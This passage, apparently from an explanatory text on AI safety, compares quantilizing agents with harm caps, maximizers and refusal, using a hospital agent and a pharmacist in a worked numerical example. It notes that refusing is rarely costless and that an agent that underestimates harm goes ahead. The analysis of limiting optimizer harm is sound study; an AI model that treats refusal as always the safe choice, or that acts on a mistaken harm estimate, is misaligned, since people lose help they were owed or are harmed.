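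The cap on refunds provides much of the company's protection here, and it would also protect the company from a maximizer. Quantilizing matters most in jobs where harm is harder to cap, but $k$ is also hardest to estimate in those jobs.

Refusing to act avoids the agent's own harm, but the decision to refuse depends on the same uncertain $k$, and an agent that underestimates $k$ will go ahead. Refusal is also rarely worth exactly zero, because somebody usually takes over. If the hospital's agent declines to order a drug, a pharmacist will order one and cause harm at the ordinary human rate.

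It is then useful to compare the quantilizer with the pharmacist. With scores spread evenly from 0 to $B$ and an estimate of $k = 0.01B$, the designers would set $q = 0.14$. In the worst case, the quantilizer would still do better than the pharmacist if the true $k$ was less than about seven times the estimate, but it would do worse if the true $k$ was ten times the estimate.
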